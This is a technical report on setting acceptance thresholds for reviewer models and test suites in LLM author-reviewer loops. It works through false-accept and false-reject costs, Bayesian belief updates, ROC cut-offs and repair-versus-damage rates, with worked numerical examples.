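# Choosing acceptance thresholds for reviewers in AI agent loops when errors cost different amounts

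## The decision to accept or revise, and the errors a reviewer makes

Many systems built on large language models divide a task between an author and a reviewer. The author is a model or agent that produces the work, such as a software patch, a proof, a plan or a list of citations. The reviewer judges the work, and may be a second language model, a test suite or a program that assigns scores. Based on that judgement, an orchestrator, often a few lines of ordinary code, accepts the work, sends it back for revision, starts a fresh attempt, or escalates to a stronger reviewer or a person. The acceptance threshold is the minimum level of confidence in the work at which the orchestrator accepts it. Setting this threshold is hard because reviewers can approve bad work or reject good work, and the two errors are rarely equally serious.

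Coding agents are the most familiar case. OpenAI's Codex submits each code change as a pull request, which someone reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the model that reviews every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. People sometimes leave a real fault alone and sometimes change sound code because of a baseless objection, so the remaining 54% doesn't measure how often the reviewer was wrong. Someone still had to decide whether each comment deserved more work, and in an automated loop the orchestrator makes that decision.

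The orchestrator's decision can differ from the reviewer's verdict. *Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.reviewer* provides an example from Honegumi RAG Assistant, a tool that generates optimisation scripts. A language model reviews the drafts of a script and returns "approve" or "revise" with feedback, but the surrounding program follows that verdict only for the first two drafts. It approves the third without review, to prevent an endless loop, and it approves any draft if the call to the reviewer fails. A cap on rounds is sensible, but approving the draft at the cap makes sense only if an unreviewed defect costs less than another round or a call to a human.

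### Four outcomes and four costs

The work is either correct or defective, and the reviewer either accepts or refuses it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct work** | Correct work ships | False reject: a wasted round, and the revision may break the work |
| **Defective work** | False accept: the defect ships | The author gets a chance to fix the defect, at the price of a round |

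The false-accept rate *f* is the share of defective work that the reviewer accepts. The false-reject rate *r* is the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects.

Four costs follow from these outcomes. A shipped defect costs *L*, the difference in value between shipping correct work and shipping defective work. A wasted round costs *c*, which covers the author's new attempt and its review. Revising correct work can also damage it, so a false reject sometimes leads the loop to ship a defect that the revision introduced. The fourth cost comes from stopping the loop when another round would have been worth its cost. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) traces early endings to false accepts, but a false accept does not end the loop prematurely if the author could not have fixed the defect anyway, however bad it was.

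The relative size of these costs varies widely between applications. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that pass their tests but still contain bugs, and set the cost of each at zero to eight times the benefit of a correct program. They add that the cost can far exceed the benefit in security-sensitive applications, where a bug may become an exploitable vulnerability. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, accepted somewhat more missed bugs from their deployed reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers bypass a noisy tool.

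All of this assumes a fixed definition of "correct". METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches by coding agents from 2024 and 2025. Roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's automated tests were not good enough to merge, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some broke other code or failed to fix the issue, and others were just badly written. The test suite makes no errors if "correct" means passing the tests, but it accepts many defective patches if "correct" means that a maintainer would merge them. Maintainers' judgments are also an imperfect standard. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged, although they were judging old issues without their usual automated checks.

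Test suites can also reject valid solutions. METR found that tests rejected valid patches on 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict, because developers write them to validate one particular change rather than every acceptable solution.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Papers on this subject use "false positive" in two opposite senses. Stroebl and colleagues, who write about verifiers, use it to mean an incorrect solution that passes. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) test code-review tools and count any comment on a pull request as a false positive if human reviewers had asked for no changes. The positive result is a pass in the first case and a reported fault in the second. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean that a reviewer seldom accepts incorrect work or that it seldom complains without cause.

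Knowing the field is not enough to tell what "false positive" means. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, study code review but use the term for buggy code that the model passes. Studies also count errors in different units. Zeng and colleagues count comments, and one family of tools averaged more than six false positives per pull request. That figure can't be used to estimate *r* until someone specifies how many comments amount to a refusal.

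The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid the problem, and several recent papers use close variants of them. However, the papers don't always use the same symbols to mean the same things. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses α for the false-accept rate and β for the share of correct work that passes. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, use α for the probability that one revision repairs defective work and β for the probability that one revision damages correct work. This report uses α and β as Wu and colleagues do.

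### Why a verdict needs a base rate

Suppose, as a running example, that 70% of an author's first drafts are correct and that the reviewer has *f* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.20. These error rates are close to measured ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that a language-model verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

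Out of 1,000 drafts, 700 are correct and 300 are defective. The reviewer accepts 560 of the correct drafts and refuses 140. It accepts 90 of the defective drafts and refuses 210. An accepted draft is therefore correct with probability 560/650, or about 0.86, and a refused draft is correct with probability 140/350, or 0.40.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence. Write *p* for the base rate, the share of the author's drafts that are correct, and *b* for the belief, the probability that the present draft is correct given everything observed so far. Then:

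- after an acceptance, *b* = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*];
- after a refusal, *b* = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Odds, the probability that the work is correct divided by the probability that it is defective, are often easier to work with. An acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*)/*f*, here 2.67, and a refusal multiplies them by *r*/(1 − *f*), here 0.29. The reviewer's error rates determine the multiplier, but the starting odds depend on the author, so the same verdict from the same reviewer can justify opposite actions with different authors.

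| Share of drafts correct | Belief after acceptance | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.84 |

If an author is right 95% of the time, a draft the reviewer refuses is still correct with probability 0.84. That makes it more likely to be correct than an *accepted* draft from an author who is right half the time. An orchestrator that sent back every refused draft from the first author would return more than five correct drafts for each defective one.

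The effect is stronger when faults are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, works through a case in which 2% of bibliography entries are bad. In that case, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer of the bad entries, but its flags are right more than twice as often (9.3% against 4.0%) because it flags far fewer good ones. The 2% is an estimate because incident studies count affected papers, not affected entries, so the benchmark's calculation covers a range of rates.

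A reviewer also adds less when the author is more accurate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines verifier gain as the share of accepted work that is correct (the acceptance precision) minus the author's own accuracy. The gain is 16 percentage points in the running example and 3 for the 95% author.

A second acceptance multiplies the odds by 2.67 again only if the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, and reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. The rates *f* and *r* also aren't fixed properties of a reviewer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* treats the false-accept rate as varying from one piece of work to the next, and cites evidence that stronger authors make errors that are harder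 to catch. A better author therefore raises *p* but may also raise *f*.

### Discrimination

Youden's index, or discrimination, measures how informative a reviewer's verdicts are as a single number, *J* = 1 − *f* − *r*. A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer with *J* = 0 accepts correct and defective work equally often, so both multipliers equal 1 and its verdicts do not change the belief. In the running example, *J* is 0.50.

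*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends *J* for comparing language-model judges because it does not depend on the base rate. Plain accuracy does. With the 95% author, a reviewer that accepts everything is right 95% of the time, while the reviewer in the running example is right just under 80% of the time. The first reviewer scores higher on accuracy even though it is useless, and its *J* is zero.

*J* alone cannot set a threshold, though, because it weighs the two errors equally. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware designs written in Verilog, showing each model correct and buggy modules one at a time. Eleven of the 12 accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they refused ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 mini had *f* = 2.6% and *r* = 53.5%, which gives a *J* of 0.44, not far below the 0.50 of the mathematics verifier in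 Gupta and Joshi's survey. If the author is right 70% of the time, an acceptance from GPT-4.1 mini would raise the belief that the work is correct to 0.98, and a refusal would lower it to 0.56, so the work would still be more likely correct than not. For the mathematics verifier, the figures are 0.85 and 0.36.

Changing the prompt alone can move a reviewer between such profiles. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its verdicts on a set of short Python tasks, false accepts fell from 3.7% to zero, but false rejects rose from 35.9% to 74.1%, so *J* dropped from 0.60 to 0.26. Jin and Chen conclude that the best prompt depends on the costs. They are right, because the version with the lower *J* is the better choice if a shipped defect is expensive enough.

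### Verdicts, feedback and two kinds of loop

A reviewer usually gives reasons for a refusal, and those reasons can be wrong even when the refusal is right. Mahmud audited 1,309 correct detections of buggy modules and found that 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. A spurious critique is an objection to a fault that the work does not have, and it can accompany a justified refusal as easily as a false reject. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for refusing correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic error, often without a checkable counterexample, and in another 14% it invented a requirement.

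The value of good feedback depends partly on the author model. Reux and colleagues ran review loops on TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code. For the weaker author, a Qwen model, feedback added 11 to 20 perfectly executed edits. Gemini 3 gained only five from feedback and benefited more from accurate verdicts that kept the loop from accepting too soon.

The harm from refusing correct work also depends on what the orchestrator does with refused work. A resampling loop discards it and starts a fresh attempt, so the feedback goes unused and the wrong refusal reduces "throughput, not precision" (*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*). A repair loop revises the refused work, so a spurious critique becomes an instruction to change something that was not broken. Wu and colleagues illustrate the worst case, in which the reviewer refuses a valid plan, the repair breaks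 it, and the reviewer then accepts the broken version.

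## The acceptance threshold for a single decision

The simplest orchestrator decides once, on one draft, and pays a fixed price for each kind of mistake. Let C_FA be the regret of accepting defective work, meaning how much worse off the system is than if it had refused the draft. Let C_FR be the regret of refusing correct work. If the draft is correct with probability *b*, accepting it costs (1 − *b*)·C_FA on average and refusing it costs *b*·C_FR. Accepting is at least as good when

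(1 − *b*)·C_FA ≤ *b*·C_FR, which rearranges to *b* ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two regrets. In terms of odds, the rule is to accept when *b*/(1 − *b*) is at least C_FA/C_FR. In the running example, the belief is 0.86 after the reviewer accepts and 0.40 after it refuses.

| C_FA : C_FR | Threshold | Action if the reviewer accepts | Action if the reviewer refuses |
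|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | Accept | Refuse |
| 10:1 | 0.91 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1:5 | 0.17 | Accept | Accept |

The orchestrator follows the reviewer's verdict only at a cost ratio of 1:1. At 10:1, where shipping a defective draft costs ten times as much as rejecting a correct one, it should reject even a draft that passed review, because a 14% chance of a defect is too high. At 1:5, where rejecting a correct draft costs five times as much as shipping a defective one, it should ship a draft that failed review, even though the draft is more likely defective than correct.

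Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated this rule for machine-learning classifiers. He recommended training a classifier on the data as they are and then applying the costs to its probability estimates, because rebalancing the training data to make a classifier more cautious had little effect on the standard methods he examined. By the same logic, a reviewer should estimate how likely the work is to be correct, and the orchestrator should apply the costs. An orchestrator that skips this step is in effect assuming equal costs. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, use a probability threshold of 0.5 by default. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes this default as most likely not optimal when costs are unequal.

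Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. His example is a standard dataset on bank loans, whose cost table lists 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. With one customer for each of the four outcomes, the bank loses 4 units. With four customers who all borrow and repay, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but the table gives a difference of 6. The loan threshold is still correct, because 5 and 1 are the correct regrets even though the totals are wrong.

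Other mistakes do change the threshold. Suppose that refusing a draft sends it to a person who charges *h* and always returns correct work. Accepting a defective draft costs the defect loss *L*, but refusing it would have cost *h*, so C_FA is *L* − *h* and the threshold is 1 − *h*/*L*. If *L* is twice *h*, the threshold is 0.50. Someone who enters all of *L* as C_FA gets 0.67 and pays the person to work on drafts that should have been accepted.

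### What one review is worth

A review has value only if some verdict would change the orchestrator's action. In the running example, the reviewer accepts 90 defective drafts in every 1,000 and rejects 140 correct ones. If a false accept and a false reject each cost one unit, accepting all 1,000 drafts without review costs 300 units, because 300 are defective. Following the reviewer's verdicts costs 90 + 140 = 230 units. The reviews therefore save 70 units per 1,000 drafts, or 0.07 units each, and the orchestrator should skip the review if it costs more than that.

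At 10:1, refusing everything costs 700, whereas following the reviewer costs 90 × 10 + 140 = 1,040. The reviewer is informative (its discrimination *J* is 0.50), but at this ratio the orchestrator does better to ignore it. A verdict is useful only if the threshold lies between the belief after a refusal and the belief after an acceptance. For this author and reviewer, that means a cost ratio between 0.67 and 6.2. The review is most useful at a ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*), or 2.3, where an orchestrator without a review would be indifferent between accepting and refusing. Its value at that ratio is *p*·*J*·C_FR, or 0.35 times the cost of a false reject.

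Whether a stricter reviewer is useful depends on the cost ratio. With the error rates Mahmud measured for GPT-4.1 mini, the cost per 1,000 drafts at 10:1 falls from 700 to about 450. At 1:1 the same reviewer is worthless, because even the drafts it refuses are more likely to be correct than wrong.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. They paired JEV, a cheap model that returns a verdict with probabilities and no text, with each of several more expensive judges, and tuned the confidence cut-off below which JEV's verdict went to the other judge. For the five judges that were no more accurate than JEV on the tuning data, the procedure chose the lowest possible cut-off and never sent them a verdict.

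### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers face the same question when parts arrive from a supplier. In *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of his management book *Out of the Crisis*, Deming compares the cost *k*₁ of inspecting one part with the cost *k*₂ of dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part. The factory should inspect none of the parts if the defective share is below *k*₁/*k*₂, and all of them if it is above. This is equivalent to the threshold 1 − *h*/*L*, with *k*₁ in place of the person's charge *h* and *k*₂ in place of *L*.

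One television manufacturer spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit. Replacing a bad one later cost $30, so the break-even share was 1 in 100, but only about 1.5 in 10,000 were bad. Testing wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, which for a set with 60 circuits added up to almost 10% of the cost of making the set. At a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even share was 1 in 2,000. At least 1 transaction in 1,000 contained an error, so Deming recommended checking them all.

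The rule assumes that inspection catches every fault, but Deming says a checker doing such clerical work may find only half of the errors. If so, a check in the bank example saves an average of 0.5 × 0.001 × $500, or 25 cents, which equals its cost. An orchestrator that calls an imperfect reviewer has to make the same correction and also subtract the expected losses from false alarms.

Deming rules out inspecting only some of the parts because he assumes a stable process, in which a sample from a lot carries no information about the rest. Every untested part has the same chance of being bad, so the same action is best for all of them. Samples become informative when quality swings unpredictably. For that case, when *k*₂ is between 10 and 1,000 times *k*₁, Deming gives a rule devised by Joyce Orsini, which is to test 200 parts and screen the remainder if any of them is bad. An author model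 that has just changed version is closer to this case than to the stable one.

Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, compared the rule with several factory cases and found that practice followed it. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually make full inspection unnecessary, but in several of the cases that had not happened after a long time. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the rule also assumes that a defective part always makes the final product fail its test and that a good part never does. This assumption fits software poorly, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the final tests.

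### From a belief to a cut-off on a score

Many reviewers return a score instead of a verdict, so the orchestrator has to choose the minimum score it will accept. Raising this threshold lets fewer defects through but also rejects more correct work. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, with the false-accept rate *f* on the horizontal axis and the share of correct work accepted, 1 − *r*, on the vertical axis.

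To find the best point on the curve, start with a cut-off so high that nothing passes and lower it a little at a time. Each step admits some more correct drafts, which saves *p*·C_FR times the rise in 1 − *r*. It also admits some more defective ones, which costs (1 − *p*)·C_FA times the rise in *f*. Lowering the cut-off pays as long as the saving exceeds the cost, so the best point is where the slope of the curve has fallen to

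(1 − *p*)·C_FA / (*p*·C_FR).

The slope at any score equals the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common that score is among correct drafts than among defective ones. Multiplying this ratio by the author's base odds *p*/(1 − *p*) gives the odds that the draft is correct, so the slope condition and the belief threshold are the same rule if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios. Otherwise, the curve has dents and can have the required slope at several points, and choosing among them requires comparing the costs at each.

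The idea comes from signal detection theory. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who must decide whether a varying voltage contains a signal or only noise. They showed that the best receiver outputs the likelihood ratio of the voltage under all the usual definitions of "best", which differ only in where they place the cut-off.

A reviewer that returns only pass or fail gives a single point on the graph, joined by straight lines to the corner where everything passes and the corner where nothing does. In the running example, the lines have slopes of 0.29 and 2.67, which are the factors by which a refusal and an acceptance multiply the odds. A cost ratio of 10:1 requires a slope of 4.3. Neither line is that steep, so the best point is the corner where nothing passes.

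A score can help in such a case. Suppose the reviewer in the running example gives each draft a score, and the scores follow two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for defective drafts and 1.37 for correct ones. A cut-off of 0.52 reproduces *f* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.20. The table gives the cost per 1,000 drafts, counting the less costly error as one unit.

| Cut-off | *f* | *r* | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 1:5 |
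|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 300 | 3,000 | 300 |
| −1.12 | 87% | 0.7% | 265 | 2,608 | **283** |
| 0.06 | 48% | 10% | **210** | 1,492 | 479 |
| 0.52 | 30% | 20% | 230 | 1,040 | 790 |
| 1.75 | 4% | 65% | 466 | **575** | 2,283 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 700 | 700 | 3,500 |

The bold figures are the lowest costs achievable with any cut-off. At 10:1, the pass-or-fail verdict saved nothing, but the score behind it saves 125 units per 1,000 drafts because the orchestrator can pick out the drafts the reviewer is most confident about. Any fixed cut-off implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors, even if nobody chose that ratio. The reviewer's original cut-off of 0.52 is optimal only if a false accept costs about 1.9 times as much as a false reject.

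### Why a stronger author needs a different cut-off

If the costs stay at 10:1 and the reviewer stays the same, but a new author's drafts are correct 95% of the time, the required slope falls from 4.3 to 0.53 and the best cut-off falls from 1.75 to 0.21. If the orchestrator kept the old cut-off, errors would cost 637 units per 1,000 drafts, compared with 500 for accepting everything and 326 for the new cut-off. The old cut-off is therefore worse than having no reviewer, because it rejects 65% of the 950 correct drafts to catch at most 50 defective ones.

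Elkan proved the general correction. If only the base rate changes, from *p* to *p*′, the odds that a draft with a given score is correct change by a factor of [*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Here the factor is 8.1. A draft exactly on the old borderline, with a belief of 0.91, has a nearly 0.99 probability of being correct if the stronger author wrote it.

The correction assumes that correct drafts and defective drafts each get the same spread of scores as before. If the stronger author's mistakes are harder to catch, the reviewer's curve will have to be measured again.

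Differences between kinds of work can be just as large. Li and colleagues had GPT-6 check JEV's verdicts when JEV's confidence fell below a cut-off, and looked for the lowest cut-off that kept the pair within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy. On RewardBench, mostly everyday comparisons between answers, no verdict needed checking. On HaluEval, a test of factual support, the cut-off was 0.8. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is right, it was 0.99, and 90% of the verdicts went to GPT-6.

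### Where the premises fail

The derivation takes the costs as known, the belief as calibrated and the decision as final. Agent systems can break each of these premises.

The cost of an error varies from one piece of work to the next. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses it $20 if not. The bank should therefore approve a $20 payment if the probability that it is legitimate is at least 0.66, but a $1,000 payment only if that probability is at least 0.96. A coding agent that edits both help pages and login code similarly needs different thresholds for each, and a single average cost would be wrong for both.

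A belief is calibrated if 90% of the drafts assigned a belief of 0.9 are correct. Reviewer scores often fall short of this, by amounts that vary with the material. Li and colleagues compared JEV verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95. When the two candidate answers were written in the same style, 5% of those verdicts were wrong. When the worse answer was written more elaborately, 17% were wrong. A threshold of 0.91 would call for trusting most of the first group and none of the second, but both groups' scores fall in the same range. On free-form answers with no reference text, JEV's confidence averaged 0.91, but its verdicts agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time.

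Rescaling the scores doesn't reliably solve the problem. A correction that Li and colleagues fitted on a small sample improved JEV's probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on the other two benchmarks. For classifiers that exaggerate their probabilities but still rank cases in the right order, Elkan suggests skipping the formula and finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired threshold. That can't help where the ranking fails, as it did on the free-form answers, where JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

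Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, bounds how often a system misses critical events when its probability estimates are wrong. A small model monitors a stream of sensor readings, estimates the probability that something critical is happening, and calls a large language model if the estimate exceeds a limit. If the estimates are never off by more than ε, missed critical events make up at most the limit plus ε of all readings. This guarantee is weak when critical events are rare. With a limit of 0.02 and an ε of 0.03, misses are at most 5% of readings, so if only 5% of readings are critical, the system could miss every one and still satisfy the bound.

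Authors usually resubmit refused drafts, sometimes after making them worse, so C_FR depends on what the author does next and on the threshold applied to the next draft. The orchestrator may also have a third option, such as requesting a second review. It can estimate *f* and *r* only from a limited sample of labelled work.

### Capping an error instead of pricing it

Sometimes nobody can say what a defect costs. Deming admits that his own rule has this problem once a faulty product reaches a customer. He says that the repair is only a small part of the loss, and that the business lost through an unhappy customer may be enormous and is impossible to estimate.

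Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, give a method that doesn't require knowing what each error costs. They wanted rules that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Their method limits the rate of rejecting a true hypothesis to a tolerable level, then picks the rule within that limit that least often accepts a false one. If the hypothesis is "this draft is defective", the orchestrator caps *f* and then makes *r* as small as it can. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule accepts exactly those drafts whose likelihood ratio exceeds some constant. Setting a threshold by capping *f* and setting it from error costs therefore both select a point on the same ROC curve.

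In the running example, a cap of 5% on false accepts puts the cut-off at 1.64 and rejects 61% of correct work. For the 70% author, this cut-off minimises expected cost only if a false accept is 8.7 times as costly as a false reject. For the 95% author, the ratio would have to be 71. Any cap implies such a ratio, and calculating it lets designers check whether they would defend it. If both errors cost one unit each, the cap results in a cost of 442 units per 1,000 drafts from the 70% author, compared with 300 for accepting everything.

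Capping *f* also doesn't determine the quality of the shipped work. Under the 5% cap, about 5% of the accepted drafts are defective if the author is right 70% of the time, but 23% are if the author is right 30% of the time. Promising users a level of quality requires capping the share of accepted drafts that are defective, which in turn requires estimating how often the author is right.

Capping the defect rate is the better choice when a defect has no credible price but someone can state a tolerable rate, as with a security hole or harm to a patient. Wang's system minimises the cost of calls subject to a limit on missed critical events. Li and colleagues minimised fees while allowing accuracy to fall by up to two percentage points, and they note that known error costs would have determined the threshold directly. When a defect does have a price, such as the cost of an hour of rework, a cap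 ignores useful information.

In a footnote, Neyman and Pearson qualify this by saying that they treat every error of a given kind as equally bad. They add that other notions of value may apply if someone uses the accepted samples and discards the rest. An agent loop does this when it ships some drafts and discards others.

### Two opposite rules of thumb

Whether a reviewer should put more weight on avoiding false accepts or false alarms depends on the consequences of each error. Neyman and Pearson discuss a similar question that Laplace had studied: how many of a court's judges should have to agree before it convicts a prisoner. They write that whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on such things as whether the punishment is death or a fine, and how dangerous released criminals are. Mathematics can control the two risks, but the investigator has to decide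 how to balance them.

Taken literally, both maxims make the reviewer pointless, because the surest way to avoid accepting a defect is to refuse everything and the surest way to avoid a false alarm is to accept everything. Read as advice to be very strict or very lenient, each works well at some cost ratios and badly at others. The strict cut-off of 1.75 is the best one at 10:1, where the lenient cut-off of −1.12 costs more than four times as much. At 1:5, the strict cut-off costs eight times as much as the lenient one.

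The author's accuracy matters as much as the costs. The table shows the values of C_FA/C_FR at which the orchestrator should overrule the running reviewer's pass-or-fail verdict.

| Share of drafts correct | Accept even refused drafts if the ratio is below | Refuse even accepted drafts if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 5.4 | 51 |

If a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject, the orchestrator should accept everything from the 95% author, refuse everything from the 30% author and follow the reviewer only for the 70% author. "Avoid false alarms" can therefore be the right maxim for a strong author even when shipping a defect is several times worse than refusing correct work, and "avoid false accepts" can be right for a weak author even when the two errors are almost equally bad.

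Trębacz and colleagues prefer fewer false alarms, which makes sense if C_FR includes both the minutes lost on a baseless alarm and the true alarms that engineers will later ignore as a result. For security-sensitive code, C_FA can be larger still, and it then makes sense to accept more false alarms to miss fewer defects.

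## What it costs to reject correct work

In a repair loop, the harm from rejecting a correct draft depends on how the author then changes it. For example, an orchestrator might be able to either ship the current draft or pay for one revision and ship the result.

If the draft is correct, a revision costs *c* and ruins the draft with probability β (the damage rate), which loses *L*. If the draft is defective, a revision costs *c* and fixes it with probability α (the repair rate), which gains *L*. The two regrets are therefore:

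- for refusing correct work, C_FR = *c* + β*L*;
- for accepting defective work, C_FA = α*L* − *c*, the gain the orchestrator gives up by not revising.

Both go into the threshold C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR). The round cost cancels in the denominator, leaving (α + β)*L*, and dividing by *L* gives the break-even belief:

*b* ≥ (α − *c*/*L*) / (α + β).

Wu and colleagues use the same boundary in their stopping rule, with a minimum gain in place of *c*/*L*.

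Suppose α = 0.6, β = 0.1, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2. A false reject then loses 12 units, 10 from expected damage and 2 from the wasted round. Rejecting a defective draft saves 58, so the break-even belief that a draft is correct is 58/70, or 0.83. If β is 0.3, a false reject loses 32 and the break-even belief falls to 0.64. If *c*/*L* exceeds α, no draft is worth revising, however bad it looks.

### Which drafts to send back

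The table applies both thresholds to the running reviewer (*f* = 0.30, *r* = 0.20).

| Share of drafts correct | Belief after acceptance | Belief after refusal | Drafts to send back if β = 0.1 | Drafts to send back if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.11 | All | All |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.22 | All | Refused only |
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.40 | Refused only | Refused only |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.84 | None | None |

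For the 70% author, the orchestrator should follow the reviewer's decision. For the 95% author, it should ship even the drafts the reviewer rejects. A rejected draft from this author is correct with probability 0.844, and a revision would raise that to 0.853. That improvement is worth 0.9 units, less than the 2 units the round costs. If β were 0.3, a revision would lower the probability to 0.68.

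The next table gives the average cost per draft, counting shipped defects and revision rounds but not the first review.

| Policy | 70% author, β = 0.1 | 70% author, β = 0.3 | 95% author, β = 0.1 | 95% author, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship every first draft | 30.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Revise refused drafts | 19.5 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| Revise every draft | 21.0 | 35.0 | 13.5 | 32.5 |

Compared with revising every draft without review, using the reviewer saves the 70% author only 1.5 units per draft when β is 0.1, but 12.7 when β is 0.3. The reviewer saves more when revision does more damage to correct drafts, because it keeps most of those drafts from being revised.

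The best cut-off for a reviewer that returns a score also depends on the damage rate. With the bell-curve scores of the running example and the 70% author, the best cut-off is 1.22 if β is 0.1, and it rejects 44% of correct drafts. If β is 0.3, the best cut-off is 0.50, almost exactly the reviewer's original setting.

### Why expensive defects do not always justify strictness

When the cost of a round, *c*, is small compared with the loss from a defect, *L*, the break-even belief is close to α/(α + β), which does not depend on *L*. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.57 if *L* is 10, 0.83 if it is 100, and 0.854 if it is 1,000. It never exceeds 0.857, however large *L* is.

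The reason is that *L* appears on both sides of the choice. Both the present draft and the revised one might contain a defect, so making defects ten times as costly makes the expected loss from shipping either draft ten times as large. The choice then depends on which draft is more likely to be correct. With fixed error costs, a cost ratio of 10:1 required a belief of 0.91 that the draft was correct. In a repair loop with nearly free rounds, the cost ratio is α/β, which doesn't depend on how serious defects are.

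The threshold exceeds one half only if revision repairs defective work more often than it damages correct work. Suppose revision repairs defective work with probability α = 0.2 and damages correct work with probability β = 0.4. The threshold is then at most 0.33, so the orchestrator should ship the 70% author's refused drafts, which are correct with probability 0.40. That is poor for a security-sensitive system, but revision would lower it to 0.36. The loss from a defect affects the decision again once the orchestrator can escalate to someone whose work is more reliable than the author's revision.

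### Measured rates of repair and damage

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for 11 language models. They asked every question twice, showing the model its first answer the second time, and checked whether each answer was correct. Their "confidence level" is the probability that a correct answer stays correct (1 − β), and their "critique score" is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct (α).

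The table shows some of their results on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The last column gives the break-even belief if rounds are free.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | α | β | α/(α + β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 78.1% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 81.3% | 84.0% | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
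| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 92.1% | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| GLM4 9B, GSM8K | 64.9% | 63.7% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3% | 82.3% | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, BoolQ | 65.5% | 75.9% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

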